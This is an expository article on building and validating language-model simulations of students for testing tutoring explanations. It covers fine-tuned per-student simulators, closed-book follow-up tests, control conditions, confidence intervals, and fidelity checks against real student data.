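A developer with records of real students can train a language model to reproduce their answers, including their mistakes. StudentSim, which researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois published in September 2026, does this for individual students. It starts from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model small enough to run on local hardware.

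One student rarely produces enough data to train a model, so Yang and colleagues train in two stages. They first train a model on the pooled records of 100 to 200 people in a subject, which teaches it the common mistakes and the form that answers take. They then copy the model for each student and continue training the copy on that student's own records, which number about 1,000 in chess, 150 in mathematics and 70 in English writing. This produces 60 simulators, 30 for chess players, 15 for learners of English and 15 for mathematics students.

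In the training data, 80% of records pair a problem with the student's actual response. The other 20% contain a problem, the student's wrong response, a tutor's guidance and the correct response. At test time, the simulator receives a description of a student and a new problem, with or without guidance, and produces a chess move, an essay, a corrected phrase or a multiple-choice answer.

Yang and colleagues use two measures, both scored from 0 to 1. One of them, behavioural fidelity, is how closely the simulator's response matches what the student did before any guidance. In chess, it is the share of positions in which the simulator chooses the player's move. In mathematics, it is the share of questions on which the simulator picks the student's answer from up to four options. The other options are common answers from other students.

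In English writing, the fidelity score compares the errors in the learner's essay with those in the simulator's. If the learner made 8 errors per 100 words and the simulator made 6, the similarity is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Half of the score is this similarity for all errors together, and the other half is the average of the same calculation for seven types of error, such as misspelling and grammar.

Guidance responsiveness is how often the simulator gives the correct response after receiving the problem, the student's mistake and the tutor's guidance. The correct response is a chess engine's best move, the teacher's correction of a phrase, or the right answer to a mathematics problem.

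Yang and colleagues compared StudentSim with GPT-5.4, a much larger OpenAI model, which they prompted to act as each student:

| Subject | Fidelity, GPT-5.4 | Fidelity, StudentSim | Responsiveness, GPT-5.4 | Responsiveness, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 | 0.515 | 0.719 | 0.907 |
| English writing | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| Mathematics | 0.612 | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.918 |

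StudentSim did better on every measure, but its largest fidelity advantage, in chess, overstates the gain from its training. Its chess prompts included five likely moves from Maia2, a program that predicts human moves at a given playing strength. The researchers left these moves out of GPT-5.4's prompts so that its score would reflect its own ability to model the player. Maia2 alone scored 0.454, so the gain from StudentSim's training is better measured as about 6 points over Maia2 than as 28 points over GPT-5.4.

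Some of that gain seems to come from modeling the individual player. Yang and colleagues show one position in which three players made three different moves. Their StudentSim simulators predicted all three correctly, while Maia2 predicted the same move for everyone and GPT-5.4 got all three wrong. This is a single example, but Maia2 takes only a player's rating into account, so it could not have distinguished between players of the same strength.

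In mathematics, the students answered 70.6% of the test questions correctly. A program that ignored the student and always answered correctly would therefore have a fidelity of about 0.71, higher than either simulator. GPT-5.4 may have scored below this because it imitated weakness on questions that the student got right. A tester would need a separate score for the questions that students got wrong, since those distinguish a student from a good solver.

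Responsiveness has a more basic weakness, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. It measures whether the simulator reaches the correct answer after guidance, not whether it does what that student did after receiving the guidance. The chess and mathematics data could not show what students did with the guidance, because a language model wrote it afterwards and the students never saw it. In English, teachers made the corrections and a language model wrote the text around them, but the measure still compared the simulator's answer with the teacher's correction, not with the learner's next attempt.

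Suppose the twelve-year-old answers 3/9 to 2/5 + 1/4, reads an explanation of common denominators and still answers 3/9. A simulator that repeated 3/9 would match her exactly but lose a point for responsiveness. GPT-5.4 corrected 71% of the mathematics mistakes and StudentSim corrected 92%, but nobody knows which is closer to the rate for real students. That rate would depend on the help they received, just as success on the retry did in the LearnLM trial.

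StudentSim's training has the same bias, because every example with guidance ends in the correct response and none shows a student whom an explanation failed to help. A simulator trained this way may learn too readily from a poor explanation. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) proposes the stricter standard that a simulated student should keep its misconception until the feedback addresses the reasoning behind it.

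The simulator may not even need the guidance to score well. Some of the chess guidance names the best move, so the simulator can copy it. Yang and colleagues argue that copying can't be the whole explanation, because StudentSim also did well when the tutor only asked questions. In one case, the tutor hinted at a queen check without naming the square, and StudentSim found the move while GPT-5.4 chose a different one. But StudentSim's training included many positions paired with the engine's best move, which may have taught it to find such moves without guidance. Testing this would require running the same positions again with the guidance removed.

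The measure also covers only the problem the student just got wrong, so it resembles the second try in the LearnLM trial more than a follow-up test with new questions. Yang and colleagues leave for future work how students retain and forget knowledge over time.

Small tests of such simulators can also be unstable. On a sample of 315 mathematics records, the same trained model had a responsiveness of 0.565 in one run and 0.952 in another. Yang and colleagues attribute this to rounding differences that tip close decisions, and report that the score is stable on the full set of 879 records. Their explanation is not entirely convincing, because the change amounts to about 120 more correct answers, and changes to independent close decisions should mostly cancel out. A difference between two explanations measured with this kind of simulator is therefore hard to trust without several runs of the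 test.

Training on records is the best choice when a team needs realistic mistakes and has enough data. The second condition is hard to meet, since the 15 English learners had each written between 84 and 141 essays, while the median learner in the same collection had written three. A team with less data about each person could stop after the pooled stage and simulate a typical student, as Yang and colleagues did when they used StudentSim to train a chess tutor.

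### Learning histories and mastery graphs

A single simulator can also imitate individual students without being trained separately for each one. In *Who Am I?*, Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026) use each student's recent history to write a profile, which a shared simulator reads to imitate that student. Their data come from 670 students on a mathematics platform and include 66,705 answers and 1,775 conversations with human tutors.

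Duan and colleagues simulate a student with two language models. The first reads the student's last eight answers and last three conversations, then writes a profile of her skills, progress, recurring mistakes, conversational behaviour and writing style. The second uses this profile to predict her next message to the tutor. They trained the second model on real conversations, then trained the first with reinforcement learning, giving a higher reward to profiles that led the second model to assign a higher probability to the student's actual messages.

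The system outperformed GPT-5.4 prompted with the student's history, scoring 0.644 against 0.495 for matching the type of message the student sent and 0.516 against 0.466 for matching its correctness. Most of the gain on message type came from training on real conversations, since a simulator with that training but no student history scored 0.586. That simulator scored 0.465 on correctness, no better than GPT-5.4, so the gain there came from the later steps, including the profiles.

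This approach addresses the main weakness of StudentSim's responsiveness measure because it tries to predict what the student actually wrote after the tutor's message, right or wrong. It suits a team that wants to test a tutoring conversation and has past conversations to learn from. However, predicting a student's next message is not the same as predicting whether the student can solve a new problem a week later, and the correctness score is only 0.516.

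An and colleagues handle prior knowledge differently, by having a separate program, rather than the language model, choose the simulated student's answers. They divided an algebra textbook into 864 small pieces of knowledge and listed which ones each SAT question requires. Each simulated student is a set of probabilities, one for knowing each piece. For each question, the program draws at random whether the student knows each required piece, with a 5% chance of a slip on a piece she knows. If a question needs three steps and she has a 0.8 chance of knowing each, she gets through all three with probability (0.8 × 0.95)³, or about 0.44. Missing definitions do not count against her, because even weak students tend to remember vocabulary. The language model only writes the student's reasoning afterwards, to fit the chosen answer.

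This produced the spread of scores that the prompts had not: 85.2% for the near-expert, 57.8% for the average student and 44.1% for the struggling one. The mistakes also fit the profiles better. A simulated student with weak foundations got 39.3% right on questions that needed only early chapters and 75.0% on those that needed only later ones. An and colleagues had no data from real students, so the figures show that the program follows its profiles, but not whether real students with those profiles would get the same scores.

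The mastery graph has the same limitation as Bayesian knowledge tracing in a follow-up test, because reading an explanation does not change its probabilities. It is more useful for checking test questions or practice software against simulated students with known weaknesses, if the team can do the considerable manual work of building it.

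## Running and scoring a simulated follow-up test

The procedure is much the same for every kind of simulated learner. A tester who wants to know which of two explanations of 1/3 + 1/4 works better would:

1. Describe the learners the explanations are for, including what they cannot yet do.
2. Give a simulated learner a pre-test.
3. Reset it and show it one of the explanations.
4. Cut off the assistant and, for a true follow-up test, remove the explanation too.
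5. Set questions that the explanation did not answer.
6. Repeat with the other explanation and with control texts, over many learners and questions.
7. Calculate the learning gains and compare them.

Each step leaves the tester with choices, and some of them change the score far more than swapping one decent explanation for another.

### The learner and the pre-test

If the prompt describes only "a weak seventh-grader", the tester can't judge whether a later right answer shows learning. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to state what the learner knows at a given moment, what causes its mistakes and how its knowledge changes. It grades simulators from E0, where the developer sets no limits, to E4, where the developer fits both the knowledge and its changes to records of real learners. At E1 the learner has a fixed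 set of skills, so no explanation should produce a learning gain. For a follow-up test, the simulated learner therefore needs at least a rule for updating what it knows.

*AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) uses such a rule. Its simulated student has a list of skills, each marked as mastered, unmastered or tied to a false belief, such as the belief that "twice as many" means two more. After each message from the tutor, a language model updates the list and is then prompted again for an answer that should fit the list.

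A simulated learner can be reset, so the same questions can be used before and after teaching, as long as the tester does reset it. In *TeachBench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), the student model answers the exam questions and then begins a new conversation with the teacher. In *EducationQ* (Shi, Liang and Xu, 2025), the student still has its earlier working in view when it answers the same questions again, so some of the gain may come from reviewing its own reasoning.

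An average gain can also hide losses. In one test by Shi and colleagues, a language model taught a copy of itself, and the copy's score on 198 difficult science questions rose from 47.0% to 59.6%, a net gain of 25 questions. Their ratio of losses to gains implies that the copy corrected 34 of its wrong answers but missed 9 questions it had previously answered correctly.

### Open-book and closed-book tests

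The easiest design leaves the whole lesson in the model's context, the text it receives along with each question. This is an open-book test, so it measures only assisted success, like the twelve-year-old's first sum with the explanation still on the screen. Li and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both test this way. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) also uses this design. Its student model answers the original problem several times after the conversation, and the score is the share of correct answers.

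Letting a simulated student see what it was told while it takes the test can greatly raise its score. Ambati and colleagues took 40 cases in which a simulated student lacked one skill or held one false belief, and told the student the final answer without any method. The student got 82.5% of the problems right with the answer in view and 7.5% without it.

But if the tester only deletes the explanation, the language model's score should return to its pre-test level, because reading a text does not change the model. The tester also has to choose a way to carry the lesson over to the follow-up test.

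Ambati and colleagues kept the simulated learners' skill lists as they stood after the tutor's message and deleted the problem and the conversation, so only the lists carried over to the follow-up test. They then set 300 new problems that needed the same skills. Accuracy was 5.0% with the original lists and 67.7% with the lists that followed a relevant explanation. Four unhelpful kinds of message, including the bare answer, left the lists unchanged, so accuracy stayed at 5.0%.

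Much of this clean separation comes from the prompt, which tells the model to leave a skill unchanged after praise, a request to retry, irrelevant information or a bare answer. The result therefore mostly confirms that the model followed the rule. The skill list is also coarse. A relevant explanation changed the skill to "mastered" in 39 of 40 cases, and two students with identical lists will score the same whichever explanation they read. A test like this can detect an explanation that misses the student's difficulty, but it can't rank two explanations that both address it.

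Notes keep more of the explanation. The learner writes down what it took from the lesson, the tester deletes the lesson, and the learner takes the test with only its notes. *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) uses this kind of design with Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. The model reads ten simulated days of conversations, revises its notes each night, and then gets new tasks with only those notes to help it.

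If the simulated learner copies the whole explanation into its notes, the test becomes open-book again, so the tester should limit the length of the notes. The learner may also re-solve the problem while taking notes and write down a correct rule that the explanation never gave. Comparing the notes with the explanation should reveal most of these cases.

The tester can also train the model on the explanation, which changes its weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes an early version, in which a student model gets explanations during training but not during the test. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite a passage as a list of implications, trained it on the list, and then asked it questions without the passage. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, but only after reinforcement learning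 had taught the model to write lists that were good to train on. The score therefore depends on the rewriting as well as the passage.

Training can also make a model dependent on explanations. In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023), models trained with explanations in their input did worse when the explanations were removed than models that had never had them. The students in Turkey who practised with GPT-4 had a similar problem.

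Notes are probably the most practical choice for comparing explanations written in ordinary prose. Training a fresh copy of the model on each explanation takes more compute, and one short explanation may barely change the copy.

### Choosing the questions

The least demanding test repeats the problem the assistant has just explained. An explanation can score well on this test by giving away the answer, which matters even more once the assistant trains on the score. Shi and colleagues reduce the risk by hiding the multiple-choice options from the teacher. Li and colleagues go further by giving the teacher only the topics behind each exam question.

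New questions of the same type are better, but a learner can pass them by copying steps. Suppose an explanation is just a list of steps: multiply the two denominators to get the new one, multiply each numerator by the other fraction's denominator, and add the results. A learner that follows the list gets 7/12 for 1/3 + 1/4 and 13/20 for 2/5 + 1/4, so it passes a test of sums. If the tester then asks which is larger, 5/8 or 7/12, the same learner gets 60/96 and 56/96 and adds them to get 116/96, which doesn't answer the question. A learner that understood why the denominators have to match would stop at 60/96 and 56/96 and choose 5/8. On a test of only sums, the list and a full explanation could receive the same score.

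Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents*, wrote questions to expose this kind of copying. Their simulated learners studied English grammar for a simulated year, kept summaries, and sat monthly tests. Some questions reviewed the month's material. Others, called trap questions, looked like earlier exercises but needed different reasoning. In one, the right word changed from "broken" to "breaking". A learner whose prompt described shallow, test-driven study did best on the review questions but was among the worst on the traps. The model may partly have been acting out its description, but a learner with no such description also did badly on the traps.

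The choice of questions also affects the results of tests with people. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), an AI tutor used questions to lead one group through their mistakes, while other groups only received explanations. The first group scored 9 percentage points higher on new questions matched to the practice. The groups did not measurably differ on a harder challenge question or on a type of question that the session had not taught, so a test limited to those would have shown no measurable benefit.

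A question is also useless if the learner could already answer it. *Can an LLM dream?* keeps a test fact only if the model acts on it in fewer than 20% of attempts with empty notes. Questions about adding fractions would fail this filter with almost any current language model, so a tester who applies it may have to teach an invented rule or notation instead. Some questions will pass the filter only because the learner had bad luck, and its score on them will rise on a retest without any teaching, so the tester should measure the starting score again after choosing the questions.

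A delayed test is meaningful only if the developer has built in forgetting. *Agent4Edu* (2025) does this with the function 1/(1 + e^−(n − i)), where i is the step at which the learner stored a fact and n is the current step. If the function gives the chance of losing the fact, that chance is 0.73 after one step and 0.95 after three. But nothing in the formula depends on the explanation, so the learner would forget a vivid explanation and a dull one at the same rate. The delayed test would only reproduce the developer's forgetting curve. Having the learner revise its notes each night is a little more promising, because merging notes can lose details, but there is no reason yet to think a model loses the same details as a child.

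### Control explanations

Scores can rise a long way without any teaching. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, people went from 15% to 64% of the available points on the untaught type of question, and the rise was similar in every group. Simulated learners need controls for such improvement and also for re-solving. Three are worth running every time:

- **No explanation.** The learner simply takes the test again, which shows how much its score changes by chance or through a second attempt.
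- **A bare "that is wrong".** The learner hears that its answer to the practice problem was incorrect but gets no help, which shows how much it improves from the correction alone.
- **A fluent explanation of a different error.** The learner reads something as long and as confident as the real explanation that does not address its difficulty.

The last control takes the most care to write. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, the irrelevant text explains a different error from the same area of mathematics. One language model writes both the relevant and irrelevant texts under the same constraints, so they differ mainly in relevance. For a student who adds the tops and bottoms of two fractions, the irrelevant text might explain a mistake in multiplication. An explanation of how to simplify fractions would be a poor choice, because it teaches that 4/12 equals 1/3, which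 is part of what the student needs. The simulators in that experiment corrected their answers almost as often after the irrelevant text as after the relevant one.

If an explanation contains solved examples, the tester should also give the simulated learner the examples without the explanation. In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* (2023), a student model's accuracy on new questions rose from 55% to 61.6% after it saw examples with a teacher model's explanations. Examples alone raised it to 59%, a rise more than half as large.

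The results of Li and colleagues depend even more on the choice of control. Their student, the small language model Qwen2.5-7B, got 60.5% right without teaching on mathematics questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. A bare list of the relevant topics raised this to 64.9%, and the best AI teacher raised it to 68.2%. When three of the teachers also had example problems, their gains over no teaching were between 2.7 and 4.1 points, less than the 4.4 points gained from the list alone. In physics, the choice of control reverses the conclusion. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as its teacher, the student scored 3.1 points lower than it did untaught but 2.1 points higher than it did with the list.

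An invented example shows how to read such results. Suppose a simulated learner takes the same follow-up test in four conditions:

| Condition (invented figures) | Success | Gain over no explanation | Gain over irrelevant explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 30% | – | – |
| Irrelevant explanation | 76% | 46 points | – |
| Explanation A | 78% | 48 points | 2 points |
| Explanation B | 80% | 50 points | 4 points |

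Of A's 48 points, 46 also appear when the learner reads about the wrong error. B ranks two points above A whichever control the developer subtracts, so there is little evidence that either explanation teaches anything. A developer who ran only the first control would report that both work extremely well.

The two-point lead could still reflect a large difference in teaching. If the learner would have re-solved 76% of the questions anyway, only the other 24% could show an effect. A helped on 2 of those 24 points and B on 4, which would make B twice as effective. This calculation assumes that re-solving is equally common in every condition, and these four scores can't show whether it is.

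### What repetition buys

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so testers run it many times. Suppose each percentage in the invented example came from 100 independent runs. The 95% confidence interval for B's lead would then be about ±11 points, far too wide to choose between the explanations. With 10,000 runs for each explanation, it would shrink to about ±1.1 points, and B's lead would look secure.

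But averaging 10,000 runs only establishes that this simulator scores B higher on these questions. Suppose the simulator does better after any longer text, and B gains three points because it is longer than A. This is a systematic error, meaning it pushes every run in the same direction, so averaging cannot remove it. Without it, B would be one point behind A.

The 10,000 runs might consist of 20 questions, each put to 10 personas 50 times, so they are not 10,000 separate pieces of evidence. If B's lead varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for its average lead across questions is roughly −3 to +7 points. Running the same 20 questions again will hardly narrow that interval, but using 80 questions would halve its width.

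Li and colleagues held three conversations with each AI teacher, which is sensible because an assistant may explain a topic well once and badly the next time. After each conversation, the student answered each of the 166 mathematics questions 64 times, giving nearly 32,000 answers per teacher. Still, the best and worst teachers differed by 1.6 points, or fewer than three questions. One of the two lowest-scoring teachers was the student model teaching a copy of itself.

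Ambati and colleagues' interval takes better account of this issue. Each of their 40 teaching cases came with seven or eight of the 300 new problems, and results on problems from the same case are likely to be correlated. They therefore resampled whole cases and recalculated the gain. The gain over irrelevant feedback was 62.7 points, with a 95% interval from 53.2 to 71.6. Treating the 300 problems as independent would have given an interval of roughly 57 to 69. The problems covered only four skills, so even the wider interval is weak evidence about the gain on other skills.

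A tester can resample personas in the same way, keeping all of a persona's answers together. Reporting results separately for each kind of learner is also useful, because an explanation might help one kind and confuse another. In the same experiment, accuracy rose from 0% to 70.0% for students who lacked a skill and from 10.0% to 65.3% for those with a false belief.

A test usually has too few underlying language models to resample, so the tester should report the result for each. Shi and colleagues had the same AI teacher instruct three different student models, which gained 12.6, 8.6 and 7.1 points. But the ranking of three teachers was the same with every student, and the best teacher led the second by 4.0 to 4.6 points each time, so the comparison was much more stable here than the gain itself. *Evaluating Explanations* proposes averaging over a range of student models, but an average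 alone would hide cases where the better explanation depends on the model.

For the invented example, a useful report would state that B led A by 2 points, with an interval from −3 to +7 over 20 questions, and that both scored within 4 points of an irrelevant explanation. It would also state that B led by 5 points with a second underlying model and trailed by 1 with a third. These results would give a team no good reason to replace A with B.

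## Checking that the simulated learner behaves like a student

Even a carefully controlled result, such as B's lead over A, only shows how a program behaves. Before using it as evidence about twelve-year-olds, a tester needs to know the simulator's fidelity, or how closely it matches real learners on a stated measure. A simulator can match students on one measure but not another. It might score as low as a real student but miss different questions, or write like a student but correct its answer after any remark. The tester therefore needs to check three things: how much the simulated learner knows, how it makes mistakes and talks, and what makes it change its mind.

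### How much it knows

*Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested whether 11 language models could perform at the level of a given school grade. The questions, 249 in mathematics and 240 in reading, came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American students in grades 4, 8 and 12 and publishes the share who chose each answer.

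To put models and students on one scale, they used the Rasch model, a standard tool in test design. It gives each question a difficulty b and each test-taker an ability θ. The chance of a correct answer is:

P = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b))

The researchers estimated b from the share p of students who got the question right, as log((1 − p)/p), and set the average student's ability at zero. If 70% of students get a question right, b is about −0.85, and the formula gives the average student a 70% chance of getting it right and a test-taker with θ = 1 an 86% chance.

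They then converted each model's ability into a percentile, with the average student at 50 and θ = 1 at about 84. This assumes that students' abilities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The NAEP data contain only totals for each question, so the researchers could not check the spread, and percentiles far from 50 are approximate.

Most models scored far above average when they were not told to act as a student. When the prompt told them to answer as an average student in the grade, some hardly changed. Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta, went from the 99.6th percentile to the 97.6th in grade 4 mathematics. Others fell well below average, such as Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller open model that dropped from the 99.6th percentile to the 18.5th on the same questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo came close to average in mathematics for grades 4 and 12, at the 44.7th and 45.5th percentiles,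 but it reached only the 11.7th for grade 8, which a team that checked only the other two grades would have missed.

The grade instructions helped on average. In grade 4 mathematics, the models' mean distance from the 50th percentile shrank from 40.5 points to 27.5. But no combination of model and prompt matched the average student in every grade and subject, and two models tuned for teaching were no closer than general ones. Some matches were probably accidental. Llama 2 13B, which is weak at mathematics, scored near average in grade 8 mathematics without any instruction, but it was at the 95th percentile in grade 8 reading.

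These models are now old, but the 2026 models that An and colleagues tested had the same difficulty playing a struggling student. Srivatsa and colleagues recommend at least three checks before a model stands in for students. The model's ability should be close to the average for the grade it is simulating, its ability should rise from one grade to the next, and a prompt that works for one grade should work equally well for the others.

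In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results from NAEP questions by simulating whole classes. They prompted ten open models to answer 631 multiple-choice mathematics questions as students at four skill levels. A class of 300 had 75 students below the basic level, 105 at the basic level, 75 proficient and 45 advanced. For each question, the researchers compared the share of simulated students who answered correctly with the share of real students who did.

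With Google's Gemma-3-27B, the two shares correlated above 0.70 in all three grades. Averaging the results of three Gemma models raised the correlations to 0.75 in grade 4, 0.76 in grade 8 and 0.82 in grade 12.

A correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so this is consistent with the failure to imitate an average student. Suppose real students solve three questions at rates of 80%, 60% and 40%, and simulated students solve them at rates of 98%, 94% and 90%. The correlation is 1, because each 20-point drop in the real scores comes with a 4-point drop in the simulated ones. But on the Rasch scale above, the simulated students would be at about the 99th percentile. A simulated class can therefore show which questions are harder even if none of its students is realistic.

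In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, instructions to act as a weak, average or strong student typically changed a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The researchers also asked the models to estimate how hard each question was for people. Averaging each model's estimates over the different prompts raised the mean rank correlation with real difficulty from 0.28 to 0.35, and GPT-5's from 0.34 to 0.47. The researchers attribute the gain to averaging out noise, not to successful simulation of students.

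Part of the success of simulated classes may have the same cause. In one of Acquaye and colleagues' experiments, giving 50 simulated students first names from varied ethnic backgrounds raised the grade 4 correlation from 0.62 to 0.72. Enlarging the class from 50 to 300 raised it only to 0.69. A first name carries no information about a child's algebra, so the names may just have made the answers more varied, or the model may have acted on stereotypes about them. The researchers could not tell which.

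Models that were good at the questions were often worse at simulating a class. Llama 3.3 70B solved 92% of the questions by itself but produced relatively poor simulations, while Gemma-3-27B solved 83% and produced better ones. Wrong answers distinguish hard questions from easy ones, and a strong model produces few of them. Lower accuracy doesn't guarantee a good simulation, however, since Llama 3.1 8B solved 81% of the questions, about as many as Gemma-3-27B, but the correlations for its simulated classes were only 0.42 to 0.44.

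The researchers also asked the models directly what percentage of students would solve each question. The correlations with the real percentages were close to zero, between −0.14 and 0.14, so it is unlikely that the models had memorised NAEP's published results. This also suggests that asking a model to predict a student's score can be unreliable, although such estimates can do better on other tests. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, which showed the models the correct answer, the average correlation for SAT mathematics was 0.41.

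Simulated classes were much less accurate at predicting which mistakes students make. The most common wrong answer among simulated students was also the most common among real students on only 31% to 47% of questions, depending on the model. Choosing at random among the wrong answers would match on 25% to 33% of questions, so the weakest models did about as well as chance. Acquaye and colleagues put chance lower, at 20% to 25%, because they count the correct answer as an option.

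A simulated class is therefore most useful for choosing the questions in a follow-up test. It could help a tester make the pre-test and post-test equally hard, or drop questions that nearly every student would solve. It is a poor guide to whether an explanation corrects the mistake children usually make, because the simulated students may make a different one.

### How it makes mistakes and talks

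Testers can compare simulated learners with real students on what they say in tutoring conversations, as well as on right and wrong answers. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, using about 1,900 online conversations between middle school students and trained tutors on Eedi, the platform from the LearnLM trial. Each conversation was about one multiple-choice mathematics question. They gave a simulator the real conversation up to a certain point, had it write the student's next message, and compared this with the student's actual message.

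They used seven measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- **Type of message:** whether both messages do the same thing, such as give an answer, seek information or acknowledge the tutor.
- **Correctness:** whether both are right or both are wrong, when the tutor has asked a question.
- **Error:** whether the simulated message contains the real student's mistake, when the student made one.
- **Knowledge:** whether both messages would change a separate model's estimate of the student's skills in a similar way.
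- **Meaning and wording:** two measures, one comparing the overall meaning and the other the words.
- **Tutor's reply:** how well the simulated message leads into the tutor's real next message, according to a language model trained on the tutors' writing.

The researchers compared three ways of making a simulator. First, they prompted GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini to act as students. Second, they fine-tuned two small Llama models, training them further on real students' messages. Third, they used a simple form of reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model wrote several replies, and the researchers scored each reply by its average on the measures, then trained the model to favor the higher-scoring ones.

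The results below are for 382 conversations that the researchers kept out of training:

| Simulator | Type of message | Correctness | Same error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, basic student prompt | 0.500 | 0.593 | 0.022 | 0.546 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning first | 0.576 | 0.587 | 0.009 | 0.599 |
| GPT-4.1, with a summary of the real conversation | 0.510 | 0.676 | 0.187 | 0.603 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.066 | 0.738 |
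| Llama 3.1 8B, with reinforcement learning | 0.684 | 0.576 | 0.053 | 0.739 |

Fine-tuning made a small model better than much larger prompted models at matching the type and meaning of a student's message. Adding reinforcement learning helped very little overall and made the model slightly worse at matching students' errors, possibly because the fine-tuned model's candidate replies so rarely contained the student's mistake that there was little to reward.

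The prompted models' advantage on correctness is misleading because, as Scarlatos and colleagues explain, both the models and the students mostly answered correctly. A simulator that always answered correctly would score well on this measure without imitating any student, much as it would on StudentSim's mathematics measure.

The error scores are the most worrying result for anyone testing explanations. When a student made a mistake, the fine-tuned model reproduced it about 7% of the time. GPT-4.1 reproduced only 19% of mistakes, even when given a summary of the whole conversation that included information about them. Students are partly unpredictable, so no simulator could score 100%, but nobody knows how high the best possible simulator would score.

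Language models did most of the scoring, so the researchers also recruited three people with experience teaching or tutoring mathematics to label 190 student turns and the simulated versions of each. Their judgments generally agreed with the automatic scores, and they too rated the fine-tuned simulator's language as closest to the students'. For turns where the student had made an error, they found the same error in about 6% of the fine-tuned simulator's replies. They did not judge the knowledge measure, so its scores were not checked against human judgments.

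The simulated students' language differs noticeably from that of real students. Real students wrote about four words per message on average. GPT-4.1 wrote about eleven when given an example conversation to imitate, and the model trained with reinforcement learning wrote about two. When a tutor asked whether a student was happy to enter an answer, the student replied "yes". The fine-tuned model wrote "yes thank you", while GPT-5 mini wrote a punctuated sentence that named the option it would enter.

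Scarlatos and colleagues, citing Martynova and colleagues (2025), report that simulated students often fail to reproduce basic features of students' language. The teachers' complaints about role-played students, described earlier, are consistent with this. Fine-tuning corrects some of these problems, but the fine-tuned students all sounded much alike, whereas some real students wrote at length and others seemed helpless throughout.

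Each of these tests covered only the next message, with the real conversation as context. In a simulated tutoring session, the simulator builds on its own earlier messages, so small departures from realistic behaviour could accumulate.

A longer-term check compares learning curves, which show how the error rate on a skill falls with practice. *TutorGym* compares the curves of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o on 30 topics with data from 192 people. The models filled in one step at a time in tutoring software, which marked each step right or wrong. They had no memory between steps, so the researchers added earlier steps and their results to the prompt. Over the 3 to 10 problems in each topic, the models' average error rates fell in much the same way as people's.

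This resemblance is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers called the curves "qualitatively quite similar" but gave no numerical measure of fit, and they averaged over every skill in all 30 topics. The averages can match even if different skills are hard for the models than for students. The models also had far more mathematical training than any student. The researchers suspect that the earlier steps mainly showed the models where to enter answers and in what order.

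Some of their other results fit that suspicion. With no earlier steps to learn from, GPT-4o produced a correct next step about 71% of the time in the same software, and Haiku about 50%. A child's error rate may fall because she is learning to find a common denominator, while a model's may fall because it is learning which box to fill in first. Their learning curves could look identical, but only the child would benefit from a better explanation of common denominators.

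### What makes it change its mind

If an explanation has worked, the learner's answer should change because of what the explanation taught. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, May 2026) describes a test of whether simulated learners' answers change for this reason.

The researchers used about 1,000 arithmetic problems from Malrule and about 1,000 multiple-choice questions from Eedi. Each problem or question came with a wrong answer and the misconception behind it. They told a language model that it was a student who believed the wrong answer was right. The model then received a message from a teacher, who asked what it now thought the answer was.

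The message took one of three forms. Suppose a student answers 3/9 to 2/5 + 1/4 because she adds the tops and the bottoms:

- **Targeted feedback** addresses her misconception, for example by explaining why she needs a common denominator.
- **Misaligned feedback** addresses a different misconception from the same area, like the irrelevant control explanation in the previous section.
- **Generic feedback** reads only "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

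Neither of the first two messages gives the correct answer. A realistic student should correct herself more often after the targeted message than after the other two. The researchers measure this with the Selective Flip Score (SFS), where a flip is a change from the wrong answer to the correct one:

SFS = F_T − (F_M + F_G)/2

F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of wrong answers that the simulator corrects after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, respectively. The score runs from −1 to 1. A simulator scores 1 if it always corrects itself after targeted feedback and never after the other two kinds, and 0 if it corrects itself equally often after all three.

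On the arithmetic problems, the simulator GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, corrected 96% of its answers after targeted feedback. It did nearly as well when the teacher explained the wrong mistake (94% after misaligned feedback) or explained nothing (93% after generic feedback). Its score is 0.96 − (0.94 + 0.93)/2 = 0.025. The paper reports 0.02, probably because the researchers calculated the score before rounding the three shares.

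The other six models also scored close to zero:

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS, arithmetic | SFS, Eedi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-80B, standard | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-80B, reasoning | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
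| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
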